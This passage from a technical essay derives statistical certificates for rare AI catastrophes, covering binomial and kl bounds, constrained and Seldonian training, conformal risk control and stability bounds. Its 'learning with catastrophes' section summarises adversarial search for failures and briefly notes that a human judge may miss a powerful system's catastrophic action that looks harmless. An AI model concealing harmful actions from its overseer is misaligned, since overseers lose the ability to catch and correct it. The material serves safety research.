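The margin shrinks as 1/√n when q̂ is a fixed rate well above zero, because the square-root term dominates. If q̂ is zero, only the last term remains and the margin shrinks as 1/n, so a hundred times as many cases makes it a hundred times smaller instead of ten. Langford traces the difference to the variance of a yes/no outcome, which vanishes as p approaches 0.

The table shows the three bounds for the same records at δ = 0.05. Each entry is the upper limit on the rate, in catastrophes per 100,000 cases.

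| Catastrophes in 100,000 cases | Binomial tail inversion | kl bound | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 387 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 388 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 19.9 | 397 |
| 100 | 118 | 127 | 487 |
| 50,000 | 50,261 | 50,387 | 50,387 |

In the last row, where half of all cases fail, the kl and Hoeffding bounds coincide, and the exact calculation's margin is still about a third smaller. Langford gives a similar small example, a weather classifier that is wrong on 38 of 100 days. Hoeffding's 90% interval for its error rate runs from 26% to 50%, and the exact interval runs from 30% to 47%. The gap is far larger for a safe system, where Hoeffding's limit on the rate after a test with no failures is 129 times the exact one.

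### The two-part certificate

To turn the rate bound into a bound on risk, let Y be the ordinary loss of a case, counted as 0 if the case was a catastrophe. The loss is then Y plus M if there was a catastrophe, so

risk = pM + E[Y].

The operator bounds p with failure probability δ₁ and E[Y] with failure probability δ₂, where δ₁ + δ₂ = δ. By the union bound, both limits hold with probability at least 1 − δ, and

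risk ≤ M × (limit on p) + (limit on E[Y]).

The two limits can come from the same cases, because the union bound does not require independence.

Y lies between 0 and 1 whatever M is, so Hoeffding's range-based bound is good enough for the ordinary part. The table shows how the certificate after a clean test depends on how we split δ = 0.05.

| δ₁ (catastrophes) | δ₂ (ordinary losses) | Catastrophe part | Ordinary part | Certificate |
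|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.049 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| 0.049 | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 0.049999 | 0.000001 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.36 |

Nearly all of δ should go to the catastrophe bound. The catastrophes contribute (M/n) ln(1/δ₁) to the certificate, and M/n is 0.1 here, so halving δ₁ adds 0.07. Cutting δ₂ from 0.025 to 0.001 adds less than 0.002, because the ordinary margin is already tiny and grows only with the square root of a logarithm. Once δ₂ is small, the exact split hardly matters, and the certificate is still 0.36 when δ₂ is one in a million. The operator must fix the split before the test, because trying several afterwards and reporting the lowest result would void the guarantee.

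Hoeffding's sharper form is also a kl bound, but it gave 0.46 on this record because it uses only the total loss. The ordinary losses add up to 5,000, half the loss from one catastrophe, so the bound must allow for the test having contained the equivalent of half a catastrophe. Counting catastrophes separately makes use of the fact that there were none.

With the 0.049/0.001 split, the two-part certificate would be 0.53 after one catastrophe, 1.76 after ten and 11.9 after a hundred. Each value is within about 0.01 of the one from Gaffke's method, and the calculation needs only a binomial calculator. Unlike the betting methods, it requires n to be fixed in advance.

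It also separates the statistics from the choice of M. The operator can publish two numbers, a catastrophe rate of at most 3.02 in 100,000 and an average ordinary loss of at most 0.056, and readers can insert their own M. Setting M to 1,000 gives a certificate of 0.09, and setting it to 1,000,000 gives 30. All these certificates hold together with probability 95%, even for values of M chosen after seeing the results, so people who disagree about M can rely on the same test.

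### Several levels of severity

Treating every serious event as the worst possible one gives a valid bound, but it can be looser than necessary. Suppose the system can also cause incidents with a loss of 100, and the test contains 20 incidents and no catastrophe. If the operator counts all 20 as catastrophes, the certificate is about 3.0. Counting each loss level separately gives a much tighter certificate.

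Wu and Seldin (2022), in *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables*, developed this idea for losses with three possible values. They write the loss as a chosen value μ, plus the amount by which the loss exceeds μ, minus the amount by which it falls short. If μ is the middle of the three values, each amount is a binary variable times a constant. The *split-kl inequality* combines an upper kl bound on the excess with a lower kl bound on the shortfall, each with failure probability δ/2.

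The plain kl bound is loose for such losses because it treats a middle value like a mix of the two extremes. Suppose losses can be −1, 0 or 1, and nearly every case has a loss of 0. After rescaling to the interval from 0 to 1, the average is about 1/2, so the kl bound is as loose as it would be for flips of a fair coin, even though the losses hardly vary.

Wu and Seldin compared four bounds on simulated losses of −1, 0 and 1, with n = 100 and δ = 0.05. When −1 and 1 were equally likely and 0 never occurred, the kl bound was the tightest, followed by split-kl. As 0 became more common, split-kl and the unexpected Bernstein bound became the tightest and stayed close to each other. In a second experiment, where 99% of the nonzero losses were 1, split-kl matched the best of the other bounds at both extremes and was tighter than all of them when about 60% of the losses were 0. The empirical Bernstein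 bound was the loosest over most of the range in both experiments. Its range term alone is 0.17 at n = 100, so the small sample put it at a disadvantage, but it is also loose in the running example, where it gives a certificate of 0.91, compared with 0.36 for the two-part method.

For more than three values the 2022 split is loose. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, replaced it with a staircase. If the possible losses are b₀ < b₁ < … < b_K, then

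loss = b₀ + (b₁ − b₀) · [loss ≥ b₁] + … + (b_K − b_(K−1)) · [loss ≥ b_K],

where a square bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Each bracket is a yes/no outcome with its own count. The inequality puts a kl bound on each one at failure probability δ/K, multiplies it by the height of the step, and adds the results.

In the example with incidents, the steps are 100 for any serious event and a further 9,900 for a catastrophe. Ordinary losses can take any value from 0 to 1, so they keep their own kl bound instead of a staircase. With δ divided equally among the three parts, the certificate is 0.49:

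- 0.41 for catastrophes, from a count of zero
- 0.04 for serious events, from a count of 20
- 0.05 for ordinary losses

The union bound also permits unequal shares. Giving 0.048 to the catastrophes and 0.001 to each of the other parts lowers the certificate to 0.39 for a test with 20 incidents, only about 0.04 above the certificate for a test with none.

Adding levels loosens the bound on each part, because the parts must share δ. With ten parts and equal shares, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(10/δ), and the catastrophe part alone would be 0.53. Unequal shares avoid most of this increase. Wu and Seldin also note that a tester can use the binomial tail instead of kl for each yes/no part, which tightens any part with a nonzero count.

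### A proposal for regulators

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a certification procedure for high-risk AI systems, modelled on aviation. A public authority sets the maximum acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions that the system must handle. The developer must then show that an upper bound on the system's failure probability is below that maximum. For each of many sampled inputs, the procedure estimates the probability that a small random disturbance causes a misclassification. It averages these estimates and adds a Hoeffding margin to get the upper bound.

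Levy and Perl's case study is a vision system for emergency braking, with a limit of 10⁻⁹ borrowed from aviation. They say Hoeffding's inequality lets the developer calculate the required sample size in advance, but they don't calculate it for this limit. At 99% confidence, a margin of 10⁻⁹ requires 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs, or 63 billion years of testing at 100,000 inputs a day. The kl bound also applies, because the averaged probabilities lie between 0 and 1. If their average were zero, the kl bound would require 4.6 billion inputs, or 126 years at the same rate.

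No model could pass at this limit with Hoeffding's bounds. Levy and Perl concede only that the bounds are "notoriously conservative" and that developers might have to retrain or abandon models that are in fact safe enough. The kl bound would cut the sample size by a factor of 500 million and be just as valid, so a regulator has little reason to prescribe the looser inequality. The kl bound would still leave a mismatch, because the aviation limit is a rate per hour of operation, whereas the procedure bounds a probability per disturbed input. The estimate for each input also assumes that certain confidence scores are normally distributed after a suitable transformation, and a sharper bound on the average cannot correct an error that this assumption introduces.

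### Certifying black-box policies

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) applies the binomial bound to reinforcement learning policies that a customer can query but not inspect. An episode counts as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a budget of safety violations, and a policy passes if the upper limit on its failure rate is at most 5%. The paper calculates how many episodes this takes at 90% confidence.

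| Failures observed | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45 |
| 1 | 77 |
| 2 | 105 |
| 10 | 306 |
| 50 | 1,202 |

Each row assumes that the evaluator fixed the number of episodes before testing. An evaluator who runs 45 episodes, sees one failure and extends the test to 77 gives the policy a second chance to pass. A policy that fails just over 5% of the time would then pass at either 45 or 77 episodes with a probability of about 14.5%, instead of the intended 10%.

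In the main experiments, GS and colleagues ran four policies on simulated robots for 10,000 episodes per setting. They used the same episodes to compute a binomial bound on the failure rate and a Hoeffding bound on the average reward. In one setting with noisy actions, a policy failed in 2.96% of episodes. The binomial upper limit on its failure rate was 3.37%, so it passed. Its average reward was 21.6, but the Hoeffding lower limit was −278. The gap of about 300 between the two corresponds to an assumed reward range of about 20,000, roughly 900 times the average reward.

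Most of that contrast comes from asking a yes/no question rather than from the choice of inequality. Hoeffding's inequality would have given a margin of 1.5 percentage points on the failure rate, and the policy would still have passed, with an upper bound of 4.5%. The inequality matters more when failures are rarer. Another policy never exceeded its safety budget in 10,000 episodes, so the binomial upper bound on its breach rate is about 0.045%, while the Hoeffding bound is 1.5%.

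A drawback of reducing the loss to a yes/no outcome is that the result depends on the threshold the evaluator chooses. For a simulated ant robot under bounded disturbances, the average upper limit on the same policy's failure rate was 80% with a safety budget of 25, 38% with a budget of 50 and 3% with a budget of 100. An operator who bounds a catastrophe rate also chooses what counts as a catastrophe, and has to write that definition down before the test for the certificate to be meaningful.

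## Training with a limit on the catastrophe rate

Counting catastrophes separately also gives the developer a second way to train. Instead of adding M to the loss for each catastrophe, the developer can look for the lowest ordinary loss among models whose catastrophe rate is at most some limit α. Write p(θ) for the catastrophe rate of a model θ and r(θ) for its expected ordinary loss. The two training problems are

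priced: minimize r(θ) + M · p(θ)

limited: minimize r(θ) subject to p(θ) ≤ α.

### From a price to a limit and back

The *Lagrangian* of the limited problem adds the limit to the objective with a weight μ ≥ 0, called the multiplier:

L(θ, μ) = r(θ) + μ(p(θ) − α).

For a fixed μ, the term μα is the same for every model, so minimizing L solves the priced problem with M = μ. Every solution of a priced problem also solves a problem with a limit on the catastrophe rate. Suppose θ* has the lowest priced total, and set the limit α to its catastrophe rate, p(θ*). A model with a lower ordinary loss and a catastrophe rate no higher than α would have a lower total than θ*, which is impossible because θ* has the lowest total.

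The reverse can fail. Suppose training can produce only three models.

| Model | Catastrophe rate | Ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.30 |
| B | 1 in 10,000 | 0.20 |
| C | 2 in 10,000 | 0.05 |

With a limit of 1 in 10,000, B is the best allowed model, but no penalty M per catastrophe gives it the lowest total loss. B beats A only if M is below 1,000, and it beats C only if M is above 1,500. C, which breaks the limit, has the lowest total loss when M is below 1,250, and A does when M is higher. If the developer can toss a fair coin for each case to choose between A and C, the mixture has the same catastrophe rate as B and an ordinary loss of 0.175. Allowing such mixtures restores the correspondence between limits and penalties, since no option has a lower total loss than this mixture when M is 1,250. Relaxing the limit by one in a million would lower the best achievable ordinary loss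 by 0.00125, which is 1,250 times the change in the limit.

The certificate does not have to include the multiplier μ, so the developer can use any value in training and change it along the way. The certificate concerns the finished model's catastrophe rate on fresh cases, and a yes/no outcome has a range of 1 regardless of μ.

A large multiplier does weaken the guarantee on performance. *AL-CoLe* (2025) analyses training with a Lagrangian that has an extra penalty term, and proves two bounds for the trained model. The bound on each limited quantity contains only a sampling margin, but the bound on how far performance falls short of the best possible contains that margin multiplied by the multipliers. Even for a single model, the Hoeffding margin at n = 100,000 is 0.0039, so a multiplier of 10,000 makes the second bound at least 39. That is uninformative, because ordinary losses never exceed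 1. The developer can still measure the model's ordinary loss on test data, but will not know how much better another allowed model could have been.

### Train, test, and possibly return nothing

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Fix α, δ and the definition of a catastrophe, and set aside the test cases.
2. Train on the remaining data by any method, including a priced loss with a made-up M.
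3. Count the catastrophes on the test cases and compute the binomial upper limit on the rate.
4. Return the model if that limit is at most α. Otherwise return no model.

For α = 1 in 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the test needs about 30,000 cases with no catastrophes. With 100,000 cases, a model can have up to four catastrophes and still pass.

If the developer tests 100 candidates on the same cases and wants to pick freely among those that pass, dividing δ by 100 raises the requirement to about 76,000 clean cases. With 100,000 cases, a candidate can have at most one catastrophe and still pass.

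A developer who can rank the candidates in advance can avoid this increase. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs* describes this option within Learn then Test, a framework that tests each candidate setting of a model against a limit. The developer fixes an order, say from the most cautious setting to the least, tests each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can return an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. So 30,000 clean cases are enough again, though one unlucky failure early in the order ends the search.

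Here δ limits how often an unsafe model passes, not the share of passing models that are unsafe. If every model a developer trains has a catastrophe rate of 1.1 in 10,000, about 3.7% of them pass the test with 30,000 clean cases, and all of those exceed the limit. Retrying raises the chance that an unsafe model passes, even with fresh test data each time. A developer who makes 14 attempts with models just above the limit has a 51% chance that at least one passes.

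Some problems need no separate test set. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* uses the *scenario approach*, which chooses a solution that satisfies the requirement on every sampled case. If the problem is convex with m adjustable numbers, N cases guarantee a violation rate of at most α when

α ≥ (2/N)(ln(1/δ) + m).

With ten adjustable numbers and a limit of 1 in 10,000, this takes about 260,000 cases. With a million adjustable numbers and the same limit, it would take 20 billion cases, and training a neural network is not a convex problem anyway.

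### Neyman–Pearson classification

The oldest version of training with a limit on the catastrophe rate comes from hypothesis testing. A classifier sorts cases into two classes, and one kind of mistake, such as telling a cancer patient that they are healthy, is much worse than the other. The developer limits the rate of the worse mistake and minimizes the rate of the other. The 2020 review *Imbalanced classification* contrasts this with the cost-sensitive approach, which requires a known cost for each kind of mistake and doesn't guarantee a limit on the rate of the worse one.

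Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, give an algorithm that works with any classifier that outputs a score. It holds back half of the dangerous cases, trains on everything else, and scores the n held-back cases. The classifier will call a case harmless if its score is above a threshold, which the algorithm sets at the k-th lowest held-back score. The probability that the true miss rate exceeds α is then at most

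sum over j = k, …, n of C(n, j) · (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ.

The algorithm uses the smallest k that brings this down to δ or below. The sum is the binomial tail for n − k misses. Since k depends only on n, α and δ, the developer can compute it before seeing any scores, and choosing among n possible thresholds takes no extra data. Even the highest threshold works only if (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, which requires at least 59 held-back cases when α = δ = 0.05.

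Tong and colleagues compared their algorithm with the common practice of setting the threshold so that the miss rate on the sample is at most α. In 1,000 simulated data sets, only about half of the classifiers produced by the common practice had a true miss rate below α, and cross-validation did no better. Their algorithm kept the rate below α at least 95% of the time.

The limit applies to the miss rate among dangerous cases, so it has to be converted into a catastrophe rate over all cases. If hazards occur in 1% of cases, a miss rate of 1% gives one catastrophe in 10,000. Certifying that miss rate takes 299 held-back hazards without a miss. A random sample would need about 30,000 cases to contain that many, so the developer can test fewer cases only by collecting hazards directly, and those hazards must resemble the ones in deployment. Sometimes there are too few to collect, as when Tong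 and colleagues apply the method to forecasts of state-led mass killings, with 60 onsets among 6,365 observations. With 30 of the onsets held back, the method cannot certify a limit below 7.4% at 90% confidence.

*Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) points out that when some training labels are wrong, the algorithm controls the error rate on cases labelled dangerous, which may differ from the rate on cases that are actually dangerous. Earlier work found that ignoring the label errors makes a two-class classifier too cautious. With more than two classes, it can make the classifier either too cautious or too lax.

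### Constrained learning

Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, extend standard learning theory to problems with several limits. In their definition, a class of models is learnable under limits if enough data yields, with probability 1 − δ, a model that comes within ε of the best allowed performance and exceeds each limit on an average loss by at most ε. They prove that this takes about as many cases as learning without limits, on the order of

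(d + ln(1/δ))/ε²,

where d measures the complexity of the class.

The theorem requires a very large sample when catastrophes are rare. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, ε should be no larger than that. Even with d = 0 and a constant factor of 1, the formula then gives 300 million cases, which is 10,000 times as many as a clean held-out test needs. The theorem explains why training under limits can work, but it is a poor way to certify a catastrophe rate.

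Chamon and Ribeiro's algorithm trains a model with the current multipliers, raises the multiplier of every limit that the model breaks on the training data, lowers the others, and repeats. They argue against fixing the penalty in advance because the resulting model may break the limit or perform badly, as models C and A do above. In one experiment, they trained a small network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Reversing the recorded gender changed about 8% of the predictions on test data when the network was trained without a limit, and less than 1% when it was trained with one.

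The guarantee for this algorithm assumes convex losses without sudden jumps, but a yes/no catastrophe loss jumps from 0 to 1, so training needs a smooth substitute, such as a predicted probability of catastrophe. The held-out test can still count actual catastrophes.

### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, put the requirement on the training algorithm. Let a(D) be the model that algorithm a produces from data D, and let g(θ) be positive when model θ behaves worse than the user allows. The algorithm is *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

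P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

To limit the catastrophe rate p(θ) to α, the user can define g(θ) = p(θ) − α. The user specifies the limit and a failure probability, and does not have to work out how heavily to penalize bad behaviour. The four-step procedure is Seldonian if returning no model counts as acceptable. An algorithm that never returns a model is then Seldonian too, so meeting the definition does not by itself make an algorithm useful.

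The response to a failed test depends on the application. The language-model version by Chittepu and colleagues reports "No Solution Found". *SNPL* (2025), a method for improving a policy on several measures at once, returns to the existing policy, which is reasonable if that policy is already acceptable.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on simulated insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes. Their limit required that a new treatment policy not make dangerously low blood sugar more common than it was under the current policy. A standard algorithm that penalized low blood sugar in its objective still often returned policies that made it more common. In 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never returned such a policy, and it found improvements with three to six months of data. The experiment is good evidence for a safety test, but weaker evidence against penalizing catastrophes in the objective,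 because the standard algorithm had no safety test and a developer could add one.

Their algorithms test the model with tools such as Student's t-test and Hoeffding's inequality. For a rare catastrophe, the binomial bound should replace both. The t-test can pass an unsafe model when the sample contains no catastrophes, and Hoeffding's inequality would require about 150 million cases to certify a rate of 1 in 10,000.

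### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control adjusts a finished model through a single setting λ, such as how confident the system must be before it acts. A higher λ must never increase the loss on any case. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the smallest λ for which

(n/(n + 1)) · (average loss on the sample at λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ target,

where B is the largest possible loss. They prove that the expected loss on a new case is then at most the target.

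To see why, suppose the new case is added to the sample. Its loss is at most B, so any λ that meets the condition also keeps the average loss over all n + 1 cases within the target. The chosen λ is therefore at least as cautious as the smallest λ that meets the target on all n + 1 cases. At that smallest λ, the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is their average, which is within the target. More caution cannot increase the expected loss, so it is also within the target at the chosen λ.

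In the running example, B/(n + 1) is 10,000/100,001, or about 0.1. That is about a third of the zero-catastrophe limit of 0.30, because it lacks the factor ln(1/δ), which is about 3 at δ = 0.05. The method avoids this factor by giving a weaker guarantee. The expected loss is averaged over the sample as well as the new case, so samples that led to a safe choice can offset samples that led to a bad one.

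Suppose the only settings are "act" and "refuse", refusing has no loss, and ordinary losses are zero. With a target of 0.1, the rule chooses "act" exactly when the sample of 100,000 cases contains no catastrophes. If acting ends in catastrophe slightly more than once in 100,000 cases, its risk is above the target, but the operator will still deploy the "act" setting for the 37% of samples that contain no catastrophes. The guarantee still holds because it limits the average risk over all samples, which is 0.37 × 0.1, or about 0.04. Markov's inequality can convert this into a guarantee that holds with 95% probability, but it only limits the risk to 20 times the target, which is 2 here.

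Similar variation appears in ordinary applications. In a test on polyp images with a target of 0.1, Angelopoulos and colleagues measured an average risk of 0.0987 over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. The measured risk therefore probably exceeded the target in nearly half of the splits. A company that calibrates thousands of devices separately may reasonably care about the average, but an operator who calibrates one system once needs a guarantee about that system, which Learn then Test provides.

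Recent extensions apply the method to systems that take actions. *CORA* (2026) keeps the rate of harmful actions among those a phone-operating AI agent executes within a budget that the user sets. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) handles losses that have no natural setting to adjust by making the policy itself adjustable, so λ changes how likely the system is to take each action.

Other work relaxes the requirement that a more cautious setting never increases the loss. An emergency stop, for example, can prevent one crash and cause another. The original paper shows that when the requirement fails, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proves that the guarantee still holds if the choice of setting is stable. If leaving out one case raises the average loss on the left-out cases by at most β, the developer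 can aim for the target minus β to keep the guarantee.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* instead allows any bounded loss but only a finite list of settings. With 100 settings and n = 100,000, the expected loss can exceed the target by up to 0.0056B, or 56 in the running example, which is the same problem as with Hoeffding's inequality. Limiting a yes/no catastrophe rate does not fix this, because an excess of 0.0056 is 56 times a limit of 1 in 10,000. The binomial test gives a much tighter bound. With 100 candidates and no observed catastrophes, it certifies a rate of at most 7.6 in 100,000.

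In *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, Bai and Ramdas (2026) make conformal risk control less cautious by letting the risk come closer to the allowed limit. In an image-classification test with a target of 15%, the average risk rose from 14.21% to 14.95%, and the average number of labels per prediction fell from 10.77 to 8.92. The guarantee still holds only on average over samples.

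### Learning with catastrophes

AI safety researchers have a similar two-part aim for systems that act over many steps. In the problem that Paul Christiano called *learning with catastrophes*, an agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 in each episode, and a judge can say whether a record of observations and actions is catastrophic. The two measures of success are the probability of a catastrophe and the reward if there is none. The judge can also assess invented records, so training does not have to wait for a real catastrophe. If a developer could search every possible environment for one in which the agent fails, they could train on that failure and repeat. That search is far too large, so developers instead train an adversary to find failures, but it may find none because it isn't good enough.

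The formulation assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe in every environment, which critics considered a strong assumption. If the judge looks only at outcomes and the environment can do anything, the environment can cause a catastrophe whatever the agent does. So either the judge must assess the agent's decisions, or the formulation must restrict what the environment can do. Another objection is that an agent willing to accept human correction might know enough to avoid catastrophes without special training. A human judge may also miss a powerful system's catastrophic action if it looks harmless.

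*Online Learning 2*, a post describing an idea of Jessica Taylor's, studies a version of the problem in which the learner chooses among several policies and a catastrophe carries a loss of 1/τ, where the risk tolerance τ is tiny. A standard method needs a number of samples that grows with the square of 1/τ. Taylor's idea is to sample from a guess about which inputs are likely to cause catastrophes. If the guess is never too low by more than a known factor a, the number of samples depends on a instead of 1/τ. According to the post, such a guess may be very hard to find because it has to work for every policy, and the learner must also know how often each input occurs in deployment.

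### Does a limit only hide the cost?

If a developer replaces M with a limit on the catastrophe rate, the expected loss from catastrophes is still M times that rate. At M = 10,000, a limit of 1 in 10,000 allows an expected loss of 1, twenty times the average ordinary loss. To keep the expected loss from catastrophes below ε, the developer has to set the limit at α = ε/M. The claim is now about a rate, but certifying it still takes ln(1/δ)/α = M ln(1/δ)/ε clean cases, as many as the zero-catastrophe limit required.

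A limit can also lead to worse choices. It treats all rates below α as equally good, so a developer would choose a model with an ordinary loss of 0.049 and 0.99 catastrophes per 10,000 cases over one with an ordinary loss of 0.050 and no catastrophes. At M = 10,000, that choice lowers the ordinary loss by 0.001 but raises the expected loss from catastrophes by 0.99. A developer with even a rough idea of M can avoid this by keeping M times the catastrophe rate in the training objective and using the limit as a test that the finished model must pass.

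## Bounds for trained models when one example can change the result a lot

The tests described so far need cases that played no part in choosing the model. A developer who has used every case for training must instead bound the risk from the training record. Suppose that the 100,000 cases in the running example are the training data.

As Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen point out in *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026), a trained model depends on the same cases used to measure its empirical risk, so Hoeffding's inequality for a single model does not apply. For example, if a million models each cause a catastrophe once in 10,000 cases, each has a 0.0045% chance of causing none in the sample, so on average 45 of them cause none. If training picks one of those 45, the zero-catastrophe limit puts its expected loss from catastrophes at no more than 0.30, although it is actually 1.

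### A union bound over a finite list

Suppose training chooses from a list of K models that the developer fixed before seeing the data. Compute a bound for every model on the list, each with failure probability δ/K. By the union bound, all of them hold with probability at least 1 − δ, including the one for the chosen model. With Hoeffding's inequality this gives

risk ≤ empirical risk + M√(ln(K/δ)/(2n)).

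For a million models, the margin in the running example rises from 38.7 to about 92. That is only 2.4 times as wide, because the margin depends on the logarithm of K.

The argument works with any bound for a single model, and here the choice of bound matters more than K. If the chosen model had no catastrophes on the training examples, binomial tail inversion at δ/K limits its catastrophe rate to 16.8 in 100,000 and its expected loss from catastrophes to 1.68.

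Holding out half the cases for testing would lower the limit further. A test with 50,000 clean cases limits the expected loss from catastrophes to 0.60. In general, after a clean record, the union bound limits the catastrophe rate to about ln(K/δ)/n, and the half-sized test limits it to about 2 ln(1/δ)/n. The test gives the lower limit when K exceeds 1/δ, which is 20 here.

A neural network with d parameters of 32 bits each is one of at most 2^(32d) models, so ln K is about 22d. If no catastrophes occur in training, the upper bound on the catastrophe rate is still 20% with 1,000 parameters and practically 100% with a million.

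### McDiarmid's inequality

To handle infinite classes, theorists study the largest gap between risk and empirical risk over the whole class. This gap is not an average of independent losses, so they need an inequality for more general functions of the sample. Colin McDiarmid published the standard one in 1989. Let f be a function of n independent cases, and suppose that replacing case i, with the others unchanged, never changes f by more than cᵢ. Then

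P(f ≥ E[f] + ε) ≤ exp(−2ε²/Σcᵢ²).

If f is an average of losses with range M, each cᵢ is M/n and the inequality reduces to Hoeffding's.

*Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding (Second Edition)* proves the bound by revealing the cases one at a time. Let Fₖ be the expected value of f given the first k cases. Then F₀ is E[f], Fₙ is f, and the steps Fₖ − Fₖ₋₁ add up to f − E[f]. Given the earlier cases, each step has an expected value of zero, so the sequence Fₖ is a *martingale*. Changing case k alone changes f by at most cₖ, and because the cases are independent, the later cases keep the same distribution. Given the earlier cases, the possible values of step k therefore lie in an interval of length cₖ. This lets us apply Hoeffding's lemma to each step, and the rest of the proof is the same as for an average.

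The related Azuma–Hoeffding inequality assumes only that step k is at most cₖ in size, so the step can range over an interval twice as long. This makes the exponent a quarter as large, which would double the margin in the running example to 77.

### The largest gap over a class

Let Φ be the largest value of risk minus empirical risk among all models in the class. Replacing one case changes every model's empirical risk by at most M/n, so it changes Φ by at most M/n too. By McDiarmid's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

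risk ≤ empirical risk + E[Φ] + M√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The last term is 38.7 in the running example, however large the class is. The cost of choosing a model is in E[Φ], the complexity term. For a list of K models, we can bound it with Hoeffding's lemma. For any t > 0,

exp(tE[Φ]) ≤ E[exp(tΦ)] ≤ K · exp(t²M²/(8n)),

because exp(tΦ) is at most the sum of the corresponding exponentials for the K models. Taking logarithms and choosing the best t gives E[Φ] ≤ M√(ln K/(2n)). For a million models this is 83, so the total margin is 122, compared with 92 from the direct union bound. The McDiarmid route is worth taking only when the class is infinite or many of its models behave alike.

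The complexity term is also proportional to M, since multiplying every loss by a constant multiplies every gap by the same constant. It can be as large as M. Suppose that, for any sample, the class contains a model that behaves well on the sampled cases and causes a catastrophe on all others. If cases rarely repeat, Φ is then close to M and the bound is useless, even if the training algorithm would never output such a model.

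### Stability of the training algorithm

We can avoid counting models that training would never return by studying the algorithm instead of the model class. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes this approach, called algorithmic stability, as probably the only other widely used way to prove generalization bounds. In 2002, Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff defined an algorithm as *γ-uniformly stable* if replacing one training case never changes the trained model's loss on any case by more than γ.

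Stability means that replacing training case i with a fresh case and retraining changes the loss on the original case i by at most γ. The retrained model was not trained on the original case, so the average loss on training cases and the average loss on new cases differ by at most γ in expectation.

For a bound that holds with high probability, Bousquet and Elisseeff applied McDiarmid's inequality to the gap of the trained model. Replacing one case changes the risk by at most γ and the empirical risk by at most γ + M/n, so with probability at least 1 − δ

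risk ≤ empirical risk + γ + (2γ + M/n)√(n ln(1/δ)/2).

In the running example, the margin is 775γ + 38.7. The coefficient of γ grows as √n, so if γ is of order 1/√n, the margin never shrinks below a constant, even though the expected gap goes to zero.

Vitaly Feldman and Jan Vondrák removed most of this growth in 2018 and 2019, and by 2020 only a factor of ln n was left. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, removed that as well. They prove that for every k ≥ 2

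(E|gap|ᵏ)^(1/k) ≤ 33kγ + M√(2k/n).

At n = 100,000, the 2020 result has a coefficient of nearly 580 in place of the 33. Choosing k close to ln(1/δ) and applying Markov's inequality gives a margin of order

γ ln(1/δ) + M√(ln(1/δ)/n).

The loss range is in the second term, which has the same form as Hoeffding's margin. This term remains even when γ = 0, as for an algorithm that ignores its training data. The new result also has larger constants. With k = ln(1/δ), its margin in the running example is 269γ + 210, which is lower than 775γ + 38.7 only if γ exceeds 0.34, where both margins are above 300.

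*The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (Dewasurendra, 2026) shows that uniform stability and a bounded loss can't give a better rate in general. For any large enough n and any γ up to M, there is a learning problem whose gap reaches a constant fraction of this margin, capped at M, with probability at least δ. The same problem works for all but extremely small δ. Each case in the problem has a huge number of random yes/no features. The algorithm adjusts its predictions when one feature is, by chance, "yes" in about five eighths of the sample, which lowers the loss on the sample but not on new cases. This produces the γ ln(1/δ) term. The M term comes from a coin flip in each case that raises or lowers the loss by M/4, whatever the algorithm has learned.

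Rare catastrophes produce much less variance than that coin flip, so the M term can be smaller for them. In *Algorithmic Stability I*, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen prove a bound that uses the variance V of the trained model's loss on a new case. Its margin is of order

γ ln(1/δ) + √(V ln(1/δ)/n) + M ln(1/δ)/n.

In the running example, the last term is 0.30 times an unspecified constant. But V is the true variance, as in Bernstein's inequality, so we can't infer that it is small from a training record without catastrophes.

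A harder problem is that γ is likely to be huge, because uniform stability covers every possible case, however unlikely. Suppose a model's behaviour is deterministic, and replacing one training case can change the outcome on some case from harmless to catastrophic. Then γ is at least M − 1, or 9,999. A smaller γ would require that no single replacement change which cases end in catastrophe. But replacing one case at a time can turn any training sample into any other, so the choice of training data could not affect which cases end in catastrophe. If the model's behaviour is random instead, its probability of catastrophe can change gradually, but γ = 0.01 would still require that no replacement change that probability by more than about one in a million on any case.

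### When large changes are rare

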